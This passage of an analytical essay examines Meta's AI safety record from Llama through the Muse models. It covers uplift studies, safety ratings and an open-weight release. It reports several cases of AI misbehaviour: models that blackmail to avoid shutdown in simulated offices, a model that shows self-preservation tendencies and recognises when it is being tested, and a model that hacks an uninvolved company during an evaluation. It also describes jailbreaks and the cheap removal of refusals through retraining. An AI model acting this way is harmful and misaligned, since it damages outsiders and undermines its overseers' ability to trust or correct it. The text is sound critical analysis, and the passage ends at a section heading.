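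Meta ran two uplift studies on the model, the first on hacking. Its participants were 62 volunteers from inside Meta, 31 experienced in offensive security and 31 novices. Everyone first attempted a simulated hacking challenge with internet access but no language model, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. Meta compared how many phases of the attack they completed and found no significant uplift for either group.

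Everyone worked without the model first, so practice could have improved their second attempt and made Llama look more helpful than it was. That makes the negative result somewhat more convincing. But tiredness or a slightly harder second challenge could have hidden some real help.

The second study was about chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, covering how to acquire, produce, weaponise and deliver an agent. Some teams had no formal scientific training and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams used only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3 models that could search the web, run code and consult hundreds of preloaded scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and chance of success.

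Meta again found no significant uplift, whether it pooled the results or separated them by model or type of weapon. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely. Meta says it chose the sample size after a statistical analysis, but it does not report how many teams took part.

Meta also tested whether the 70B and 405B models could carry out a ransomware attack on their own. Each controlled one virtual computer and tried to break into another that had known weaknesses. The models were good at finding open ports and network services but never gained access in 20 runs with the 70B model and 23 with the 405B.

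### What small studies can rule out

A study with a few dozen people can show that a model does not transform the abilities of a typical user, but it can easily miss a moderate effect. Suppose that each participant simply passes or fails, that a share *p* passes without the model, and that *n* people take part in each stage. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the smallest improvement that the study can reliably detect is roughly

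d ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

If half of the 31 novices passed unaided, *d* would be about 0.36, so the model would have to raise the pass rate from 50% to about 86% for the study to detect the effect reliably. To detect a rise of 10 percentage points, Meta would have needed about 390 novices. The real study was more sensitive because it tested the same people twice and counted several phases of each attack, but its finding of "no significant uplift" does not rule out an uplift.

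The ransomware test has the same limitation. If the larger model had a 12% chance of breaking in on each run, it would still fail 23 times in a row about 5% of the time. An attacker can repeat an automated attack thousands of times, so even a 1% success rate would matter.

Catastrophes may also depend on unusual people. If a model raised a determined group's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, it would multiply the danger by five, but no practical study could detect the difference. Six hours is also far less than the months a real group might spend. And a written plan shows little about whether a model can help someone fix an experiment that keeps failing, which is often the harder part of laboratory work.

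But a real attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a plan. If Llama 3 did not noticeably improve written plans, it was unlikely to turn novices into competent weapon-makers.

Meta gave the teams good tools, but it does not describe removing the model's refusals or training it further in biology or chemistry. This is the most serious gap for an open model, because anyone with the weights could do both. Under its 2026 framework, Meta tests for this before an open release. Its 2024 conclusion of low risk was reasonable for the model it tested, but less well supported for versions other people could make from it.

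### Llama 4

On 5 April 2025, Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters. Meta said that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on several tests. Maverick soon reached second place on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers. But Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release* explains that the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions, according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*.

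Meta's model card, reproduced in NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, is a better guide to the released model's performance. Maverick scored 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 49% for Llama 3.1 405B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released 11 days earlier, scored 84%.

Meta published much less about safety than it had the year before. The Llama 4 model card mentions expert-designed evaluations and red-teaming for chemical and biological weapons but gives no results. It lists the hacking abilities Meta tested, without figures. Stanford's CRFM, a centre that grades developers on disclosure, quotes a version of the card in its *Meta Transparency Report*. In that version, Meta concludes that Llama 4 does not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks. The centre gave Meta no credit for disclosing its risk test results or naming outside evaluators.

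The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) counts about one page on catastrophic risks in the Llama 4 model card, compared with 8 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 for OpenAI's o3 and 36 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and page counts are a crude measure, but anyone can check that the figures are missing. The index also lists no human uplift trial for Llama 4, although Meta had run two for Llama 3. Perhaps Meta thought new trials were unnecessary because Llama 4 still trailed the leading models, but it does not make that argument in the card.

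### Whether the 2025 framework covered Llama 4

Meta published its first safety framework only two months before releasing Llama 4. That version covered Llama 4, like any other model, only if it matched or exceeded the most advanced ones.

Meta's own description of Llama 4 gave good reason to think the framework covered it. Meta called Scout and Maverick its "most advanced models yet" and the best in their class for handling text, images and other media, according to Reuters' *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*. But Maverick was clearly behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific reasoning. The framework does not specify whether a model has to match the leading models in every area or only in one, so Meta could have argued either that Llama 4 was covered or that it was not.

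The model card suggests that Meta followed at least part of the framework. It describes using threat modelling to find out whether Llama 4 could enable "catastrophic threat scenario outcomes", which matches the framework's method and vocabulary. But the card never names the framework or gives the model a risk rating. Meta probably assessed Llama 4 for hacking under the framework and judged the risk to be moderate or lower, since the framework did not allow it to release anything riskier. Outsiders cannot confirm this, so Meta's first major release after publishing the framework provides little evidence of how the framework worked.

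Behemoth might have been a clearer test, because Meta claimed that it outperformed GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model. But Meta never released it because it performed poorly, according to the technical notes in *Llama 4*, so it is not an example of Meta withholding a model because it was dangerous.

### Meta's commercial reasons

On an earnings call in February 2024, Zuckerberg gave more specific commercial reasons for openness than he did in his letter later that year. He told investors that outside developers would improve Meta's models and make them cheaper to run, that popular open software often becomes an industry standard, and that openness helps Meta recruit good researchers.

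In November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, predicted a global open-source standard for AI models. Fortune (2024) compares this standard to Android, the phone operating system that Google gives away. If thousands of companies build on Llama, they will also write tools for it, and Meta can use many of those tools in its own products. An AI company that sells access to its models loses customers when people can run equally good ones for free. Meta sells advertising, so free models mostly hurt its rivals.

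The Llama 4 licence also protects Meta's commercial interests. Businesses with 700 million or more monthly users cannot use the models commercially on the standard terms, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. This excludes a few of Meta's largest competitors but does little to prevent criminal misuse, because criminals are unlikely to respect a licence.

The safety reasons Zuckerberg gave in the same letter may be sincere, but for most of this period they favoured the same decision as the commercial reasons, so the releases alone are not evidence of which mattered more. The commercial reasons are enough to explain the releases, and they depend on Meta's position in the market, because a company that is behind gains a lot by making its rivals' product free, while one with a valuable lead would give that lead away.

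### Uses and misuses

Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had spent less than $200 to undo the safety training of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which had taken Meta months, while preserving the model's general abilities. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute recommended that Meta invest much more in safeguards that survive retraining, so the problem was still unsolved.

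Some early misuse was petty. The senators mention people using the leaked LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations with their matches. The best-known later case was a military tool called ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that six Chinese researchers had built it on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Two of their three institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. According to The Decoder, the researchers trained the model further on 100,000 records of military dialogue for work such as processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions.

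Meta said that the use was unauthorised, and The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* notes that the licence explicitly prohibited it. ChatBIT shows that a licence gives Meta little control over users in another country. It is weaker evidence that Llama helped the Chinese military, because the base model was small and about a year old, China had capable developers of its own, and the reporting relied on research papers, which do not establish that any soldier used the tool. Within days, Meta opened Llama to American military contractors, so it evidently objected more to the user than to military use.

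The benefits are easier to find. Stanford researchers trained the first LLaMA to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca, which gave universities a cheap model to study. They soon took down the public demonstration because it gave false and troubling answers, but other groups built on the method. By March 2025, Meta had counted a billion Llama downloads. That figure includes repeated and automated downloads, so it is a poor measure of the number of users, but many companies and researchers clearly found the models useful.

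Open weights also helped security researchers. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used LLaMA-based models to search for text strings that would defeat a model's refusals. The search required access to a model's internal calculations, which closed services do not provide. The strings they found often worked on closed models too, including ChatGPT, and the researchers warned the companies before publishing. Defenders learned of a serious weakness this way, although attackers with the same weights could also have found it.

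Meta also gave away protective software, including a filter called Llama Guard. In Meta's tests, the version for Llama 3 reduced policy violations by 65% on average, but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. The filter is useful to companies that want a safe product, but it doesn't protect against users who leave it out.

### Why no catastrophe followed

Nobody is known to have caused a catastrophe with a Llama model. Defenders of open weights can fairly cite this against anyone who predicted a catastrophe from these particular releases. But it doesn't show that Meta was careful, because the models may have been too weak to do great harm even if Meta was careless.

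The absence of a catastrophe after the releases is only weak evidence against a substantial risk. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the releases carried no risk of catastrophe and that they carried a 10% risk. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 100% in the first case and 90% in the second. Seeing no catastrophe should therefore raise the probability they assign to the first case from 50% to only about 53%, or 1/(1 + 0.9).

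The weakness of the Llama models explains the lack of disasters better than Meta's care does. Meta published no tests for catastrophic misuse with the first LLaMA and lost control of it within days. Llama 3.1 could not break into a deliberately vulnerable computer. Meta deserves some credit for that release, because it tested the model for dangerous abilities and found little before publishing the weights. But publishing them would have been much riskier if the tests had found such abilities, and by late 2026 AI systems could break into real companies' networks.

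## Muse Spark: a closed release, its safety report and a breach during testing

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. It was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division led by Alexandr Wang, and it powered the company's chatbot, Meta AI. Meta withheld the weights, which it had released for Llama 4, but published far more about the dangers. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* devotes more than 50 pages to catastrophic risk, compared with roughly one page in the Llama 4 model card.

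### Reasons for a closed release

Meta presented the closed release as temporary. Quartz (2026) reports that the company hoped to open-source later versions. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include "new open source models".

Zuckerberg had given a safety reason for a closed release in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta had a better reason after testing Muse Spark, because without safeguards the model might have helped people make chemical or biological weapons, and most of the safeguards work only on Meta's own servers.

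But the test results were probably not the original reason. Futurism's *Missing Spark* dates the news of a closed model to late 2025. According to Understanding AI (2026), Meta did not finish pre-training until the end of December. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Meta therefore seems to have planned a closed release before it had a finished model to test.

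The commercial case for closing the model is not clear-cut, because a developer that trails its rivals can gain by giving its model away, as Meta did with Llama, and Muse Spark trailed too. Understanding AI cites a *New York Times* report that Meta postponed the launch from March because the model did worse in internal tests than models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark scored 52 on an index of ten benchmarks, against 57 for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

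By 2026, though, Meta had commercial reasons to withhold the weights of even a second-tier model. It had spent billions of dollars on the new division. By July it was offering outside developers a newer version through a programming interface, a service that free weights would undercut. According to Fortune (2026), Meta also said that its new methods matched Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Rivals could have learned something about the design from the weights. These reasons don't rule out a sincere concern about safety.

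### The "high" rating for chemical and biological weapons

Meta rates a model before and after adding safeguards. It cautiously rated Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards were added, because it could not rule out that the model would contribute materially to one of the attacks in its threat scenarios.

The doubt arose from Muse Spark's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus laboratories. Virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. Muse Spark scored 49.7%, level with GPT-5.4. Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta had published a year earlier, scored 26.1%, according to a chart in Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026).

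Answering questions is very different from making a weapon, so Meta also tested the steps where an attacker is likely to get stuck. On the biological steps, Muse Spark scored 50.0%, and an open-source model that Meta does not name scored 56.3%. Meta could have argued that releasing Muse Spark added little risk, because anyone could already download a model about as useful, but it still rated Muse Spark high. Under its April 2026 framework, Meta does not count existing AI among the tools that attackers already have, which may well have made the rating stricter.

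Meta then lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" by adding three kinds of safeguard. The system refuses requests on dangerous topics, detects and deters people who keep trying, and monitors users' behaviour over long periods. These safeguards depend on keeping the weights closed, so Meta limits its conclusion to the model's use inside Meta AI. In June it said that it had not tested malicious retraining of a related version because users had no access to the underlying model.

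Meta measured the refusals with BioTIER, SecureBio's set of dangerous biology questions. The deployed system scored 98.0%, above the framework's example limit of 80% and higher than all three rivals in the comparison.

A persistent attacker would do better. In Meta's modified version of StrongREJECT, a test of jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals), another AI adapted its requests over several turns and got Muse Spark to break Meta's content policy 44.6% of the time. The policy covers many kinds of harmful content, so this figure does not show how often the model would have helped with a weapon. But it suggests that refusals alone could not justify the lower rating, so the rating depends a good deal on the monitoring. Meta sensibly keeps the full details of its safeguards secret so that attackers cannot plan around them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether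 the monitoring works.

Muse Spark also wrongly refused 8.0% of the requests in OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. That is about four times the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Honesty and blackmail

Meta published these scores, in per cent, beside those of rival models:

| Test | Better score | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
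| BioTIER (dangerous biology requests) | Higher | 98.0 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 59.2 |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | Higher | 89.1 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 44.1 |
| Agentic Misalignment (harmful acts in simulated offices) | Lower | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |
| StrongREJECT v2 (successful jailbreaks) | Lower | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
| OR-Bench (harmless requests refused) | Lower | 8.0 | 8.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

MASK measures whether a model lies, so it does not penalize honest mistakes. Testers might, for instance, make the model the spokesman for a firm with something to hide. Muse Spark scored 89.1, close to the best score in the table. But passing Meta's limit of 40 is not much of an achievement, since even Gemini's 44.1 would clear it.

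Muse Spark did far worse on Agentic Misalignment, which measures how often a model does something harmful, such as blackmailing someone or leaking secrets. Muse Spark did so in nearly half of the runs, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In the best-known scenario, a model can try to prevent its own shutdown by threatening to expose an executive's affair.

The framework's limit for this test is 50, so Muse Spark passed and Gemini would have failed. The margin is small enough for chance to matter. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 50% after measuring 47.7%, Meta would need about

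n = 1.645² × 0.477 × 0.523 / 0.023² ≈ 1,280

independent runs, where 0.023 is the gap between the score and the limit. But the two zeros are more telling than the exact figure. Two competitors had already eliminated the behaviour on this test, so Meta cannot defend a limit of 50 as the best that anyone could achieve. Meta acknowledges that the model showed some tendency towards self-preservation and resistance to being discontinued, and describes this as "within acceptable thresholds" but worth monitoring.

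### Hacking and loss of control

Meta rated the risk from Muse Spark as moderate or lower for both hacking and loss of control, mainly because the model was not capable enough to be very dangerous. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, it solved 65.4% on the first attempt, against 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. With the ten attempts that the framework allows, it may well have passed the 75% threshold that triggers harder tests. On the hardest of those, CyScenarioBench, which requires a long chain of steps, as in a real intrusion, it completed none of the ten scenarios.

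The security company Irregular, which created CyScenarioBench, ran its own tests and agreed with Meta's rating. Its *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved four of six hard or expert-level tasks at least once but could not combine such skills into a complete attack. Irregular concluded that Muse Spark did not materially change the threat. This confirmation is useful, but Irregular had just started working with Meta.

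Meta assessed the risk of loss of control by looking for both the ability and the inclination to cause it. The blackmail test suggested that Muse Spark had some of the inclination, but the model lacked the ability. It scored 8.8% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden task alongside its assigned one without a monitor noticing. It also did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 on MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions, so it was unlikely to speed up AI research beyond Meta's ability to test the results.

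A rating that depends on a model's weakness is valid only until the company builds a stronger model. Meta released one three months later.

### The dates of the framework and the report

Meta dated its new framework 7 April and launched Muse Spark under it on 8 April. It dated the safety report 28 April, so the public waited twenty days after the launch for the detailed evidence.

Meta describes the report as a record of tests that it ran before deployment and used in its launch decision. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* lends this some support. It describes how Meta's scientists tested Muse Spark before its release with PropensityBench, which puts models in high-stakes simulated situations. The university developed that test with Scale AI, Wang's former company.

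But if the tests came first, Meta probably knew many of the scores when it finished the framework. It could have set the Agentic Misalignment limit at 50 because Muse Spark had scored 47.7, though there is no proof that it did, and 50 is a round number it might have chosen anyway. A score of 55 also would not automatically have stopped the launch, because Meta treats the score as one part of a wider judgement. Still, a limit that a company publishes after seeing the result is weak evidence of caution, because nobody can tell whether the company would have kept to it if the model had failed.

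Meta did not need the new framework to release Muse Spark. The 2025 version also allowed the company to release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate, and it did not cover loss of control. Adopting the new framework before the release added to the tests Meta had to pass.

The delay in publishing the report mattered less than it would have for an open model, because Meta could have changed or withdrawn Muse Spark if readers had found a serious mistake. California's SB 53 requires a public report at release for the largest models. Whether the law covered Muse Spark depends on how much computing power Meta used to train it, and whether Meta complied would depend on what else it published on launch day. In its blog post of 8 April, Meta promised that its safety reports would cover the test results, the reasons for each release, and "where our evaluations fell short".

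### A model that recognised its tests

One shortcoming was that Muse Spark often recognised when it was being tested. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, found the highest rate of this evaluation awareness it had observed.

Meta investigated further and found signs that awareness of being tested had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. It reports that none of the three concerned dangerous abilities or influenced the launch decision, and that the problem mainly involved outside tests whose materials are public. A model's training data may include such materials. On Meta's internal tests of dangerous abilities, Muse Spark hardly ever mentioned that it might be in a test.

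The weapons and hacking ratings are therefore more trustworthy than the honesty and blackmail scores, because the tests behind those scores, MASK and Agentic Misalignment, are public. Test awareness could distort the scores in either direction. A model that detects a test might hold back from blackmail it would otherwise commit. It might also treat the affair and the threatened shutdown as fiction and act as the villain, in which case the 47.7% figure would overstate the danger.

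Much of Meta's reassurance depends on what the model wrote about being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Meta concedes in a footnote that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out. Muse Spark was probably incapable of this, given how badly it did at hidden tasks, but its successors might not be.

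### Contemplating and Muse Spark 1.1

In June Meta published a shorter report on Muse Spark Contemplating, which sets several agents to work on a problem and combines their answers. The extra reasoning raised the model's score on ProtocolQA, a biology test about laboratory procedures, from 87.3% to 93.7%. Two safety scores fell slightly, BioTIER to 95.4 and MASK to 82.5, but Meta kept all the ratings the same. It did not repeat the practical hacking tests, partly because users could reach Contemplating only through a chat window, without the tools an attack would require. That argument is fair as long as access remains limited in this way.

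Muse Spark 1.1, which followed in July, was a different kind of product. Meta offered it to developers through a programming interface that let the model use tools and work as an agent. It was also much better at hacking, as these scores from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) show, again in per cent:

| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
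| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| CyberGym (real flaws in published software) | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 | 78.8 |
| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage attacks) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 |

Meta could no longer rule out a high risk rating for hacking without safeguards, even though the model still completed almost none of the multi-stage attacks. Meta added refusals and monitoring suited to the new interface, and rated the remaining risk moderate or lower. It also kept the loss-of-control rating at moderate or lower.

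The model's behaviour in tests improved even more than its hacking ability. Its Agentic Misalignment score fell from 47.7 to 1.1, and its MASK score rose to 95.7. On one test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads, attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time, down from 11.9%. This drop was especially important because the model would read strangers' web pages and files while it worked.

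These are impressive results for three months, but the fall in the blackmail score is hard to interpret. Meta may have trained the model to behave better in general, or the model may have learned to pass a famous test. Over the same period, its score rose from 29.3 to 55.1 on a Google DeepMind test of situational awareness, which measures how well a model can work out facts about its own circumstances. A model that does this better is more likely to recognise that an office scenario is staged. The same doubt applies to the zeros that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored.

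### The breach

On 5 August 2026, Mann reported in The Information that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a real company during a test of its hacking ability (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta confirmed the same day that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026).

Meta said Irregular, which was running the evaluation, had caused the incident by setting up the test environment wrongly and leaving the model with internet access. The model then "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to Meta's statement, which Shepparton News carried. CyberInsider notes that Meta did not confirm which model was involved or name the company behind the service.

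The breached company had no part in the test. One of Mann's sources said the model had entered and changed the company's internal systems. Because Meta withheld the company's name, outsiders could not ask the company how much damage it had suffered.

OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar breaches in the preceding weeks. Irregular said the Meta case arose from the same fault in its test environment that it had disclosed alongside Anthropic's announcement. One contractor's error had therefore affected at least two developers. Outside testing is usually a good safeguard, but a single mistake can affect every company that relies on the same tester.

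Two days after the disclosure, Lisa Blunt Rochester, a US senator from Delaware, wrote to Zuckerberg. She called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal standards for testing and containment (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She also wrote of the models' "successful efforts" to gain internet access. That phrase fits OpenAI's agents, which escaped from their test environment, better than Meta's model, because Meta says Irregular had left the connection open.

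She was right that nobody had told the model to attack that company, which is the more important point. Most human testers would have noticed that they had reached a real business, and stopped. Either the model could not tell an exercise from reality, or it noticed the difference and its training failed to make it stop. It may have behaved badly because it mistook a real attack for part of the test, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave well because it recognises a test.

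Blunt Rochester asked for the instructions and transcripts that could settle the matter, and asked whether the task was solvable as Irregular had designed it. That question matters because an impossible task can lead a model to cheat. In April, Muse Spark 1.0 had not cheated at all on ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks that a model cannot pass honestly. She also asked who at Meta could authorise a test with weakened refusals, whether anyone was watching in real time, and whether Meta had told any federal agency. She wanted answers by 7 September.

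When it confirmed the breach, Meta said it was still investigating. In mid-September, Ball (2026) complained in *This Week In AI Docs* that Meta had promised a full retrospective but had written only fifteen words about the website its model had breached.

### The breach and the cyber rating

The breach is consistent with Meta's rating for Muse Spark 1.1. Meta had already said that the model might be high-risk without safeguards, and a successful attack on a real company supports that judgement. Meta rated the risk as moderate or lower on the assumption that refusals and monitoring would stop customers from misusing the product. Those protections do little in a test of hacking ability, where developers often use a version that does not refuse. Meta describes such a version in its July report but has not confirmed that it was the one involved in the breach.

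Muse Spark 1.1's 0.5% success rate on CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks, looks less reassuring after the model got into a real company's systems. Irregular's simulated targets may be harder than many real ones, or this intrusion may have needed fewer steps. Either way, a model that fails nearly all of the hardest scenarios can still do real damage to an ordinary business.

The loss-of-control rating should also be re-examined. The incident was not a loss of control as the framework defines it, because people could still shut the model down. But Meta had based its rating partly on the view that 1.1 lacked the combination of abilities and tendencies that could lead to a loss of control. The model then took a harmful action that nobody had asked for, against people outside the test, after a single mistake in its containment.

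## Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder: what Meta published and what it kept closed

On 5 August 2026, the day Meta confirmed the breach, it also launched Muse Spark 1.2. Willison (2026) quotes the company's description of the model as a "coding-focused update" to version 1.1. Four more releases followed by mid-October, and Meta published the weights of two of them:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Release |
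|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Open weights |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Open weights |

Meta released Muse Glimmer on the same day as Zuckerberg's essay on spreading superintelligence. It trained the model on data from the larger Muse Spark models and compressed it to under 20 gigabytes, so it can run on a home computer with one consumer graphics card, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) explains. The licence lets people use and change the model for almost any purpose.

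Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and it is about 27 times the size of Glimmer. Only 42 billion of its parameters are active at any moment, so it runs faster than most models of its size would. According to Meta, two high-end Mac desktops can hold the whole model.

### Possible reasons for keeping Wonder closed

Wonder is the strongest of these models. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) reports that it finished two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a composite benchmark index and beat Opus on a test of long software projects. Developers can use Wonder through Meta's API or its coding agent, Muse Code.

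*Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta did not say on launch day whether it would ever publish the weights. Wang had spoken about safety more generally in September. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), he says that Meta had more powerful models in development and that safety was one of the most important topics inside the company. He added that Meta had not yet had to pause any work, and had increased its spending on safety so that it would not "hit any of the guardrails". These remarks do not explain why Meta withheld a particular model.

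In the model card, as Riley describes it, Meta does not rule out that Wonder Full would reach the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards. With safeguards, which include safety training and classifiers (a kind of filter), Meta rates the model moderate or lower for all three kinds of catastrophe in its framework. Anyone running downloaded weights could leave out the classifiers, so Meta had a good safety reason to keep Wonder closed, whether or not that was its actual reason. It also had a commercial reason, since it sells access to the model.

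A closed release also lets Meta intervene if Wonder misbehaves. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) advertises a feature, Active Focus, that keeps the model working on a hard task by trying other approaches and getting past obstacles. This is useful in an assistant but risky if the obstacle is there for a reason. Meta says the model checks in before important actions, but it may sometimes fail to.

Meta promised in April that full safety reports would explain its release decisions, and the decision on Muse Spark Open most needs explaining. Meta released both Wonder and Muse Spark Open without these reports, which it promised "soon". It is unclear whether it has published either since.

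### How Muse Spark Open could have met the threshold

Meta rated Muse Spark 1.0 and 1.1 high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. It lowered those ratings partly by deterring and monitoring users, which it cannot do when people run the model on their own computers. Yet it says Muse Spark Open met its thresholds for release, which under the April framework would mean the remaining risk was moderate or lower.

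In Meta's earlier tests, Muse Spark 1.1 refused 97.7% of the dangerous biology questions in BioTIER, and 96.8% when testers added a standard set of tricks. But Meta ran those tests on the production system with its outer safeguards on, so they don't show how often the model would refuse by itself. Meta also tested the model without those safeguards on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that require tools, and attackers succeeded only 3.4% of the time. So the model had learned to refuse some kinds of request without a filter.

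Meta trained the model further for the open release. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, quotes the model card, in which Meta says it wanted the model to be "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". This sensibly compensates for the missing filters. Someone who downloads the model and simply asks for help with a weapon will probably get a refusal.

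It is a much weaker defence against someone who retrains the model. Suppose that a share *q* of would-be attackers can get a copy without refusals, by retraining the model themselves or downloading a version that somebody else has retrained. The others get past the refusals with probability *r*. The share who obtain dangerous help is then

q + (1 − q)r

If *q* is 30% and *r* is 5%, for example, 33.5% of attackers get help. Perfect refusals would reduce *r* to zero, but 30% would still get help. On a closed service, *q* is close to zero unless someone steals the weights. With an open model, one person who publishes a retrained copy can raise *q* for everyone.

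The size of Muse Spark Open makes it somewhat harder to remove the model's refusals. Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove them from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. The computing needed for retraining depends mainly on the number of active parameters, and Muse Spark Open has about three times as many as that Llama 2 model. Memory is a bigger obstacle because all 816 billion parameters have to be loaded across many chips at once, but people can rent those chips.

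Meta also gave users the tools for retraining. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta engineers, announces that TorchTitan, a free training program, supported the model from the first day. TorchTitan can be used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores for its attempts. Meta had little way to keep these tools from people with bad intentions.

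Meta tested a version of Muse Spark 1.1 that had never had refusal training to find out what the model could do in biology and chemistry, and rated that version high. This is a serious problem because someone who stripped the refusals from Muse Spark Open might end up with a very similar model.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data would have been a better defence. But the PyTorch post says that Muse Spark Open has the same base model as the closed Muse Spark 1.3, so Meta evidently did not train a separate one for the open release. Lambert thinks the extra safety training lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by only one point. Such a small drop gives little reason to think that the model lost much of its knowledge of biology, though it doesn't prove that the knowledge remains.

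Meta could still have had good reasons for the release. Its earlier ratings were cautious, and more realistic tests might have shown that the model would not help much with a weapon. Testers might also have tried to retrain Muse Spark Open and failed to get dangerous help from it. Meta's April framework calls for that kind of test before an open release, and Meta says it evaluated the model in line with the current framework. But Meta does not say in the launch announcement whether anyone tried retraining the model, or what happened. It reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", but that may describe only the model as released, before any retraining.

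The release is easier to defend when the risk is hacking. Meta gave Muse Spark 1.1 known flaws in real software, with two hours for each, and it produced working exploits for 5 out of 869. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced 216. If Muse Spark Open's abilities are similar to version 1.1's, even a retrained copy might be far less dangerous than the best closed models. But Meta gave version 1.2 much more coding practice, which may have improved its hacking too. One of Meta's models had also already broken into a real company.

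### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI faced the same problem when it released an open model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Its researchers assumed that attackers would retrain the model, so they did it first. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes training one version on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to web browsing, and another on hacking challenges. The researchers then compared the retrained versions with other companies' open models and with leading closed ones.

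The retrained gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but OpenAI concluded that it did not substantially advance what open models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with o3 is the stronger part of this argument because it does not depend on refusals. If the most dangerous version OpenAI could produce was below the limit, it mattered much less whether users removed the safeguards. Meta could rely on that reasoning for Muse Spark Open only if it found the model less dangerous than Muse Spark 1.1 had been without refusals.

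OpenAI's method has limits too. Attackers may find better training methods later, and they will still have the weights. The company also designed the attack, chose the threshold and decided whether to release the model itself. But it published its worst-case result, which gave other researchers a specific result to criticise.

### Whether stronger Chinese models made the release safe

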